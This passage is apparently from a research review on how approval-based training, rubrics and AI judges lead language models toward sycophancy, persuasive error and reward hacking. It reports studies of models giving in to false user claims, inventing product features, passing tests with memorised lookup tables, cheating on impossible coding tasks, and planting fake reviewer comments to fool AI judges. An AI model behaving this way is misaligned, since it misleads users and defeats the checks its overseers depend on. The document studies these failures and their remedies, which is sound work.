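Cheng and colleagues calculated the rates for advice questions and harmful acts using only responses that clearly endorsed or rejected the action, typically 885 of the 3,027 advice responses. For the Reddit posts, each model had to choose between two verdicts, according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint, so a model choosing at random would have cleared about half the posters. The 51% figure therefore shows that the models were poor at recognising what the community considered wrong, but it doesn't prove a bias towards pleasing the user. The models, which included GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from August 2025 or earlier.

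The experiments with people give stronger evidence about harm. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being someone the Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that supported or criticised that person. In the third, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a supportive or critical version of GPT-4o. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they were and how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

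| Effect of the supportive reply | First imagined conflict study | Second imagined conflict study | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Supportive replies also made participants less likely to apologise or admit fault in letters to the other person in the conflict; 50% did so, compared with 75% of those who received criticism. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce its influence on their judgement. Participants nevertheless rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and were more willing to come back for advice after receiving them.

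The study compared supportive replies with critical ones and included no neutral reply. In the live conversations, the researchers told the critical version to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so some of the difference could come from criticism making people more apologetic. Nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so more willingness to apologise wasn't always the better outcome. Participants answered straight after reading or chatting, so the study measured only short-term effects.

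The ratings help explain why user feedback can encourage sycophancy. Participants judged advice about themselves, or advice they imagined was about themselves. A ChatGPT user's thumbs-up is much closer to these ratings than a hired labeller's judgment is, because labellers usually judge responses to other people's prompts and have less reason to enjoy the flattery.

### Up to 25 turns of pressure

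Most tests of whether a model gives in to a mistaken user stop after a few objections. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Sonnet 5 to play a mistaken user who never gives up. Claude responds to the tested model's last message and picks from 24 tactics, such as appeals to common knowledge or emotion. The conversation ends after 25 turns, or earlier if the tested model collapses, meaning it asserts the user's false belief as a general truth in its own words.

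Half of the 200 conversations start from a question with a false premise, and half from a request for advice that assumes a stereotype. The table shows the percentage of conversations that ended in collapse. These figures include questions the model got wrong at the start, which the second column shows separately. No commercial model started wrong on the stereotypes.

| Model | False premise: wrong at the start | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotype: within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
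|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

A small chance of giving in on each turn adds up over a long conversation. GPT-5.6 Terra started with the right position on 98 false premises but abandoned that position on 63. A constant chance of about 4% per turn would produce the same total after 24 objections. The five-turn results are therefore a poor guide to longer arguments, although few real users would argue this persistently.

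In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, and held this position until turn 12, when it agreed with the user. In its reasoning on that turn, the model wrote that agreeing would be a lie and planned a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply. Among the models with readable reasoning, the correct position still appeared in the reasoning in 50% to 89% of the examined cases where a model gave in. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models choose to please the user. The reasoning shows that the models usually still had the right answer, but it doesn't show why they gave in.

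Emotional appeals seemed to work best. The model's position weakened on 44% of turns that used one, compared with 20% for faulty logic and 22% for plain disagreement. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have used emotional appeals when the model was already wavering. The simulated user's design also mattered a great deal. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 50% of false premises within five turns when the user tailored its replies, compared with 20% when it followed fixed scripts.

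Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the conversations, including its own. A human who checked 100 turns agreed with its verdicts on 88%.

### Remedies

Users can ask for more careful reasoning. Pokharel and Agrawal found that telling a model to reason step by step, or to translate the question into English and reason there, worked better than telling it to resist pressure. SPINE suggests a limit to this approach, since the models it tested often reasoned correctly and then agreed with the user anyway.

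Developers can keep RLHF from increasing sycophancy by correcting the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to ordinary RLHF that does this, a penalty subtracted from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. Suppose a user suggests that the Apollo 11 moonwalk lasted 21 hours. In the earlier example with β = 1, a reward of 1.5 for this wrong answer raised its share of responses from 20% to 33%. A penalty of 0.66 brings the share back to 20% without changing the ratio of plain to hedged correct answers that RLHF would produce.

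This penalty stops RLHF from adding sycophancy but doesn't remove the sycophancy already in the reference policy, which would be most of it in the pipelines Yang and colleagues studied. They found that SFT examples involving personas tended to activate the sycophancy direction most, and they recommend selecting better data from pretraining onwards. The penalty also requires knowing during training which users are wrong, because penalizing every agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right.

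Better tests can stop a sycophantic model from reaching users. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behavioural problems even if user trials look good. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require such tests. Developers would have to test each model separately, because related models give in to users on different questions. Huang and Cai asked two models built on the same Llama 3.1 base to judge a moral case about giving peanut cookies to a friend with a nut allergy. An opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's assistant.

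### The risk of resisting valid corrections

A model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score on SPINE because the simulated user is always wrong, but real users are often right. Their objections are evidence, and whether one should make the model reconsider depends on its initial confidence. Suppose users object to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. An objection then multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong by four. A model that started with 95% confidence should drop to 83% and keep its answer, while one that started at 60% should drop to 27% and reconsider.

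Yao and colleagues argue that a model should keep a firmly held answer when a user merely objects, give more weight to credible sources, and be less swayed by pushback the more certain it was. Each property appeared in some of the models they tested, but no model had all three. They also warn that a larger lead over alternative answers makes both right and wrong answers harder to change. A developer who counts only how often a model changes its answer could therefore mistake resistance to correction for improvement.

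Pokharel and Agrawal's study allows a rough check because it objected to every answer, right or wrong. The objection was valid only when the first answer was wrong. The table, calculated from their results, shows how often each model changed its answer.

| Model | Questions | Changed a right answer | Changed a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 49% | 79% |
| | Global MMLU | 64% | 85% |
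| Qwen2.5 7B | TruthfulQA | 36% | 74% |
| | Global MMLU | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | TruthfulQA | 21% | 64% |
| | Global MMLU | 23% | 69% |

All three models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so whether they gave in was related to whether the answer was correct. But Pokharel and Agrawal count every change as sycophancy, so some of the benefit they report from reasoning prompts could come from models keeping wrong answers. If GPT-5.4 mini had rejected every objection on TruthfulQA, it would have kept about 17 more right answers per 100 trials but lost the chance to correct about 15 wrong ones. Llama 3.1 8B would have kept 23 more right answers and lost the chance to correct 41 wrong ones.

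## Does training on approval teach models to persuade rather than be right?

A sycophantic model tells users what they already believe. Training on approval could also teach a model to argue convincingly for wrong answers when users have no opinion and can't check the answer. This would happen if wrong answers win more approval when they come with convincing arguments.

### Two ways to raise approval

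Let c be the share of a model's answers that are correct. The share that judges approve is then

approval = c · P(approve if right) + (1 − c) · P(approve if wrong)

Suppose a model answers half its questions correctly, and hurried judges accept 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The overall approval rate is 55%. If training raises accuracy to 90% and the judges behave as before, approval rises to 67%. If training leaves accuracy at 50% but makes the wrong answers so convincing that judges accept 65% of them, approval rises to 67.5%. A developer who measures only approval would see almost the same improvement in both cases, but the judges' error rate would fall from 35% to 31% in the first case and rise to 47.5% in the second.

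The hypothesis is that when judges can't fully check answers, training on their approval can lead them to accept more wrong answers without making more answers right. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Suppose a model sometimes says that the Apollo 11 moonwalk lasted 21 hours, and sometimes supports the claim with an invented reference to a mission log. If judges accept the version with the reference more often, training makes that version more common, whether or not the model has any information that the claim is false. The result is persuasive error. It is intended deception only if the model has the right answer available and gives a wrong one because people will believe it.

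### A test with human judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the hypothesis on reading comprehension and programming. In the reading task, a model based on Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in that time. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program written by a 7-billion-parameter coding model, and could run it on their own tests.

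The researchers trained the models with PPO. For the reading task, one reward model had learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, and another from people's judgements of arguments about passages like those in the task. For programming, the model earned the reward if its program passed the problem's two easiest tests, which imitated the simple tests that evaluators had written in a pilot study. A program counted as truly correct only if it passed all the problem's tests, 34 on average.

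| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed, so this is the pattern the hypothesis predicts. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. Evaluators didn't become lazier either, since they used the full three minutes on reading questions and spent slightly longer on programs written by the model after training (558 seconds) than before it (540 seconds).

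Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer at first and the other by the end, which exposed the error. After training, its arguments were more consistent. The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex control flow, so evaluators relied more on running tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

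Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Accuracy rose, and evaluators accepted far fewer wrong answers than after training on the approval-like rewards. This suggests that the choice of reward caused the problem, but the comparison is less clean for the reading task. There, rewarding only the choice of answer did not train the model to argue well, and its weak explanations often left evaluators unsure.

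Wen and colleagues call the effect "unintended", meaning that the developers didn't ask for it. The researchers also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activations. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a trigger, but did no better than chance on their own model. Their model may have had no internal signal of deception, or the detector may have measured the wrong signal.

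### Was the reward realistic?

The reading result has a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models were never given the passage. Their input was the question, the two answers and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could barely detect whether it was right. The policy received only about the first 482 tokens of each passage. The critics had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it rated 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as insufficient to settle the question.

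The policy therefore had little chance of learning to be right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model ended up giving the same letter about 98% of the time. Even the released model from before reinforcement learning chose B on 88.5% of questions. In the original experiment, accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% after, roughly what guessing between two answers would produce.

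The critics then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage. They switched to Llama 3.1 8B, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the same model and prompts but without the full passages, accuracy stayed close to chance. They say that reward hacking had already disappeared in this second run, but they count it as hacking only if accuracy falls while the reward rises. The hypothesis requires only that accuracy fails to improve, so the second run doesn't count against it. The run with full passages is evidence against the hypothesis, because it shows that ordinary preference training can reward accuracy when both models have the facts.

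Wen and colleagues replied that they left the information out deliberately, since real judges often can't read a long source either. That is true of many judges, but Wen and colleagues' paper doesn't mention the missing passages and presents the training as standard practice. The first author pointed out that judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other information to help them.

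The critics didn't repeat the human evaluation, so the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from this model still stands. They also examined the programming result much less closely. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit of 384 tokens on programs may have encouraged dense code, which would make errors harder to spot. But the programming reward matched the evaluators' verdicts reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. The programming experiment is therefore the better evidence, although it had only ten evaluators.

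### A shopping assistant that has the facts

The policy mostly lacked the facts in the reading experiment. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a case where the policy has the facts and the judge doesn't. They trained Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B as shopping assistants. The assistant sees a list of features for each of three products, some marked as unspecified. The customer needs one particular feature and sees at most the prices. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer, talked to two versions of the assistant, decided what to buy and chose which version's service it preferred. The papers call training on these choices RLHF, although no people supplied the preferences.

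*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) then examined what the trained assistants said. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard for whether it is true. When the cheapest product lacked the feature the customer wanted, Llama 3 8B claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the list left the feature unspecified, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

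The team measured four kinds of misleading language and also tested the trained model on two other collections of prompts. One, BullshitEval, has 2,400 scenarios in which a model plays an adviser or salesperson, and the other covers political questions. The table shows how much more common each kind of misleading language became after training. The paper gives the changes as percentages, but they are probably percentage points.

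| Measure | Meaning | Shopping | BullshitEval | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent language that adds no substance | +39.8 | +9.4 | +6.1 |
| Paltering | True statements that mislead by leaving something out | +57.8 | +7.9 | +4.1 |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement | +26.8 | +9.9 | +9.8 |
| Unverified claims | Confident statements without evidence | +55.6 | +9.4 | +4.2 |

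Over the same training, the share of shopping responses with the top satisfaction rating rose by 48% to more than 80%. In one example, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. The original model recommended the cheapest one that had it, at $302. The trained model recommended a $268 machine with an unspecified filter type, wrote that it "may meet your requirement", and praised it for being bagless and corded.

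An AI judge, o3-mini, produced the ratings in the table. To check it, the researchers had 1,200 people label 30 BullshitEval scenarios, with ten people for each measure in each scenario. The people barely agreed with one another, scoring from 0.03 for weasel words to 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge matched the majority on 90% of scenarios for unverified claims but only 70% for paltering and empty rhetoric. The figures for unverified claims are therefore the most trustworthy of the four. The figures for false claims about product features are more trustworthy still, because the researchers could check those claims against the list.

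These false claims go beyond errors of ignorance, since the correct information was in the model's prompt. Liang and colleagues also asked the model separately whether it believed a product had the feature. They define a Bullshit Index as

index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the probability that the model gives to a statement and whether it asserts that statement to the customer. The index rose by 0.285 after training. They conclude that the model still had the facts but had become less committed to reporting them. This is closer to deception than anything in the reading experiment. But a policy that had simply learned to say yes to every customer would also score near 1, because claims that hardly vary can't follow beliefs. The index shows that claims have come apart from beliefs, but it can't show that the model was trying to create a false belief.

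### Feedback after the consequences

A customer who rates a conversation as soon as it ends has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant's claims shape that guess. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang and colleagues propose showing the judge a simulated outcome first. The simulated customer decides what to buy, learns whether the product has the required feature, and only then picks the better service, so an assistant that wins the sale with a false promise loses approval.

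They scored each purchase by its real value to the customer. Buying a product without the required feature scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so the best choice scores 1. With PPO and immediate feedback, Llama 2 7B earned an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average value of the purchases was −0.71. With hindsight, average satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but the average value was higher, at +0.18.

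Two hundred people then tried assistants based on Llama 3 8B and trained with DPO. Each person talked to one assistant, made a decision and gave a rating from 1 to 5. They gave a second rating after learning whether the purchase met the requirement.

| Training feedback | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Value of the decision | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
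| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | +0.43 | 23% |

People were almost equally satisfied with both assistants until they saw the results. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can miss a large difference in quality. The evidence comes from real people, although the preferences used in training did not.

The method depends on several assumptions about the simulator, including that it predicts outcomes without seeing what the assistant told the customer. The assistant then can't gain by distorting the prediction, even when the prediction is wrong. But if the simulator wrongly predicts that a product will work well, the assistant will still be rewarded for recommending it.

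The simulation must also run long enough for the harm to appear. Suppose each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. Liang and colleagues show that stopping after N steps can misstate the difference between two outcomes by at most

γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9, this limit falls from 1.09 after 20 steps to 0.05 after 50. A missing product feature is obvious on the first day, while it might take years to see that investment advice was bad.

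The simulated customer must also behave like a real one. In ten test scenarios, its preferences matched the majority of 30 people every time, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. Replacing the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the smaller Llama 2 7B lowered the average value of purchases only from 0.18 to 0.12. However, shopping is easy to simulate because a list already contains the true answer. Predicting the consequences of medical or legal advice would be much harder.

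Hindsight can also miss omissions if the customer learns only about the product they bought. In one failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, so the customer got a suitable dishwasher and had no way of knowing about the cheaper one.

### Do the results apply to current frontier models?

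All the before-and-after comparisons above use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and either simulated preferences or rewards that left out important facts. *Machine Bullshit* reports index values of 0.95 for GPT-4o mini and 0.99 for GPT-4o, but the researchers tested these models only on true statements, so the models' beliefs probably varied too little to correlate with anything. They also had no earlier versions to compare them with. Prompts can also produce such language. Telling GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to serve a company's interests as well as the user's raised unverified claims by about 26 points in each, without further training.

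Newer experiments confirm that models have a strong incentive to persuade rather than be right when the reward is persuasion itself. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded small Qwen3 models for changing a receiver's beliefs. Against a stubborn receiver, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Training on ordinary approval creates a weaker incentive, because judges also reward accuracy when they can recognise it.

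Preference training may not be the main source of persuasive skill. In an experiment with human participants, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) found that supervised training on persuasive text increased a model's effect on people's attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations, while preference optimisation afterwards added nothing. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) studied models and people trying to persuade others, sometimes of a wrong answer. The models made false statements in 51% of conversations and the people in 49%. Because the models were assigned a side, this result shows what they can do on request, not what approval training teaches them.

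Frontier models can produce more right answers than weaker models, and the repaired reading experiment suggests that training will favour those answers when the reward can distinguish them from wrong ones. But people also give frontier models harder work, which judges are less able to check. Chandna and colleagues, who doubt the reading result, still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in deployed systems trained on users' ratings. They are less sure about feedback from hired annotators, who can be told to check facts. The risk for current models is plausible, and probably greatest where the person giving approval sees only the answer and never learns how it turned out. None of these studies measures how large the risk is.

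## Do automatic checks, rubrics and AI judges track quality better?

People who can't check an answer may approve a persuasive mistake, so developers look for signals that depend less on a reader's impression. Automatic checks depend on it least, but they work only for tasks with a known answer or a test. Rubrics and AI judges apply to almost any task, but models trained on them learn to exploit both. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that all these signals reduce a goal with many parts to a simple score, so very different responses can earn the same reward. For example, a program that reads only the last line of a proof gives a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score.

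### Checking the final answer

A verifiable reward is usually 1 if the response passes an automatic check and 0 if it fails. If the question is how many minutes are in two and a half hours, "150" gets 1 and "180" gets 0, however detailed the explanation. Layout and tone can raise a learned reward model's score, but they don't affect this check.

The clearest comparison is in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained the same Gemini model on competition-style maths problems with different rewards. When an answer checker set the reward, accuracy on new problems peaked at 77.3%. With a weaker AI judge, it peaked at 72.6% and then fell as the model learned to fool the judge. A drawback of the checker was that the model earned much more reward on the training problems than on new ones. This gap was far smaller with the AI judge, and Kenton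 and colleagues don't know why.

A check on the final answer ignores how the language model reached it. On a question with four options, a blind guess gets the full reward a quarter of the time. On the AIME competition, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a blind guess is right once in a thousand tries, but a flawed method that happens to reach the right number still gets the same reward as a sound one.

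### Passing tests without doing the task

A program can pass software tests and still not work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. Coding agents could see tests of each feature. The researchers then ran hidden tests that combined several features, as the written specification required.

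Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. With the coding agent Claude Code, the gap between visible and hidden test scores averaged 43 to 48 percentage points. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks needing fewer than 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks needing more than 25,000. One reason is that a program with 5 features has 10 pairs of features that must work together, while a program with 20 has 190. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but every model had one, and giving agents more attempts didn't reliably close it.

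Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which means earning reward without achieving the goal. If the term implies cheating, this label is too broad, because an agent that tried and failed to make its features work together would have the same gap. Some cases were clearly deliberate, such as a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line lookup table of memorised test inputs.

Researchers can measure cheating more directly by giving agents tasks they can't pass honestly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Claude Opus 5.5 never broke this rule, and GPT-5.6 Luna, working alone, broke it 7% of the time. When the instructions added that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents broke it.

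Anthropic has run similar tests with impossible coding problems. According to *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of the results, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% of them and the later Claude Mythos Preview on 37.5%. A prompt telling the models not to cheat lowered the rates to 37.5% for Opus 4.6 and 20.0% for Mythos Preview. Because the rates vary so much with the wording of the instructions, figures from different tests aren't comparable. The tests also used finished models, so they don't show how much of the cheating came from training on verifiable rewards.

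Training on test results could encourage cheating. By the formula for the best policy, a reward difference of 1 at β = 0.25 multiplies the odds of a passing response over a failing one by exp(4), or about 55, even if the passing response cheats. If a faulty test fails every honest solution, training can only reinforce dishonest ones.

### Dividing quality into criteria

Most requests have no single right answer to check. A rubric divides the judgment into criteria that an AI judge can mark separately. Let c be 1 if the response meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and let w be the weight of that criterion. The usual reward is

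reward = Σ w · c / Σ w

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a man with severe acidosis. A standard formula gives 780 units for a full correction, but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first, because correcting too fast is dangerous. The rubric gives a weight of 1 to each of its two essential criteria, using the formula and recommending the safe dose. It gives 0.9 to a criterion about the risk of overcorrection, 0.7 to each of three important criteria, and 0.3 to an optional one.

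The weights add up to 5.3. A response that meets every criterion except the safe dose scores 4.3/5.3 = 0.81. One that meets only the safe dose criterion scores 1/5.3 = 0.19, although it would be much safer to follow.

Despite this weakness, rubrics gave better results than asking a judge for a plain rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their best method showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall score, instead of adding up scores for each criterion. Compared with plain ratings, it raised scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by 7% on the multiple-choice science questions in GPQA. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of that gain may come from the trained model learning what that judge scores highly. The smaller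 GPQA gain doesn't have this problem.

A further experiment suggests where the benefit comes from. The table shows HealthBench scores after training with different information available to the judge.

| What the judge saw besides the response | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
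| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A reference answer and a rubric each added about 8 points when used alone, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. Part of the gain therefore comes from knowing a good answer, whether directly or through a rubric. Removing the criteria about pitfalls did not change the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are poor at predicting which errors a rubric should warn about.

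Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, scored responses using yes-or-no questions based on each user's instructions. An AI judge scored each response from 0 to 100 on every question, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores per question. Where a program could check the answer, they averaged its result with the judge's score. They used the weighted total across questions to pick the better of two responses, then trained the policy on these preferences with DPO.

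In one example, a user asked for a short greeting in Spanish. Without a checklist, the AI judge gave 100 points both to a correct translation and to a jumble of several languages. With a checklist, it gave the translation 95.2 and the jumble 0. The program alone would have passed both. The table compares the effects of checklists and a leading reward model, Skywork, on Qwen2.5 7B.

| Test | Before | Reward model | Checklists |
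|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable instructions (IFEval, lenient marking) | 75.0 | 75.8 | 77.3 |
| Detailed requirements (InFoBench) | 78.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| Several constraints at once (FollowBench) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| General chat (Arena-Hard) | 51.3 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| General chat (AlpacaEval) | 33.5 | 44.8 | 36.2 |

Checklists improved every score, but the reward model did better on both chat tests, even after correcting for style or length. The claim in the paper's title therefore holds for following instructions but not for general chat. Checklists also took a lot of computation. Grading responses to 130,000 instructions took about four days on eight high-end GPUs, although using 5 scores per checklist item instead of 25 cut the time by more than half and kept much of the benefit.

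### Meeting the criteria but missing the point

In early experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues found that the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. They stopped this by adding to every checklist a criterion that required a direct answer without off-topic material. Later studies found subtler versions of the problem.

A rubric can fail because the judge applies it wrongly or because it leaves something out. To separate these causes, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had three frontier models from different companies regrade the trained model's answers. Every 25 training steps, they measured how many of the criteria newly marked as met by the training judge were rejected by all three frontier models. On medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39%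 to 65%. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as passing an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or one that mentioned the right topic without making the specific claim required.

Training with a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, still improved rubric grades while judged overall quality fell. The frontier models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when grading with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

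About 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to avoiding errors or other faults. It is easy to list facts that belong in a good answer but nearly impossible to list every way of getting one wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't change the rubrics to test this explanation, but they found a warning sign. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much less probable those responses were without the rubric. This difference was smallest within 100 steps of when the frontier models' scores peaked, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

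*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes part of the harm from training on rubrics to adding up their points. After training on medical rubrics, Qwen3 4B's score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria, which physicians wrote to test whether an answer gets the main decision right. When told "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in text.

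The researchers saw this incentive before any training by editing the original model's answers and rescoring them. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Cutting the trained policy's answers by 42% left the physicians' score unchanged, so length wasn't the cause.

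Their partial solution is to group related criteria and award a group's points only if the response meets all of them. Suppose the acidosis rubric grouped the safe dose with the reason for a partial correction and the risk of overcorrection. A response with the wrong dose would then lose 2.6 points instead of 1, and score 0.51 instead of 0.81. With such groups, plus conditions that void a group for serious failures such as delaying urgent care, the trained policy scored 35.0 on the detailed rubrics and 36.8 on the physicians' criteria. Both scores are better than those from ordinary rubric training, but the second is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. For writing and dialogue, however, AI judges without a rubric preferred the trained policies.

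### AI judges and their biases

An AI judge can also grade a response as a whole. The reward may be a rating or the share of repeated votes that favour the response. Kenton and colleagues had their judge vote eight times on each solution, so a solution with six favourable votes received a reward of 0.75.

Developers can guide such a judge with written principles. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model uses a list of principles written by people to revise responses and to choose between pairs of responses. These revisions and choices become training data. People still decide what counts as good, but they don't have to label each response. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that the same list covers every task, whereas a rubric is specific to one prompt. But principles can't supply missing knowledge. If a judge doesn't know how long the Apollo 11 moonwalk lasted,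 telling it to prefer accurate answers won't help it choose the right one.

Policies can learn crude ways to manipulate AI judges. In the maths experiment, the policy began adding comments to its solutions that were written as if by the judge or a reviewer. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all by 60%. The judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The policy exploited the judge even sooner when the judge was asked to compare two solutions instead of grading one.

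Some judges and reward models write out their reasoning before giving a score, which seems to make them harder to exploit. When Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, the policy learned to exploit the judge faster.

The choice of judge can also decide the result. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two AI judges, neither shown a rubric, compared a model's answers to science questions from before and after rubric training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answers in about 1% of pairs, while GPT-5.6 Luna preferred them in about 90%.

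AI judges may favour their own writing or that of related models, a bias called self-preference. Models are more confident in their own answers, but this doesn't establish self-preference, because confidence needn't make their grading more generous. There is better evidence that a judge is lenient towards a policy that a similar judge trained. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family as the training judge measured a smaller loss of quality than DeepSeek did. After training, it passed answers that DeepSeek failed on nearly half of the physicians' criteria, up from about a quarter before. Neither judge came from the policy's family, so this wasn't self-preference. The policy had apparently learned to exploit weaknesses that the two related judges shared, which a developer needs an unrelated judge to notice.

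### Giving the judge a critic

A judge may miss an error that it would recognise if someone pointed it out. This is the idea behind debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. In a test by Kenton and colleagues in August 2026, one copy of the model being trained solves a maths problem, another argues that the solution is wrong, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is correct. If the solver earns a reward of r, the critic earns 1 − r, so one gains only when the other loses. Rewards from both roles update the same model, and the judge stays fixed.

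| Reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer checker | 77.3% |

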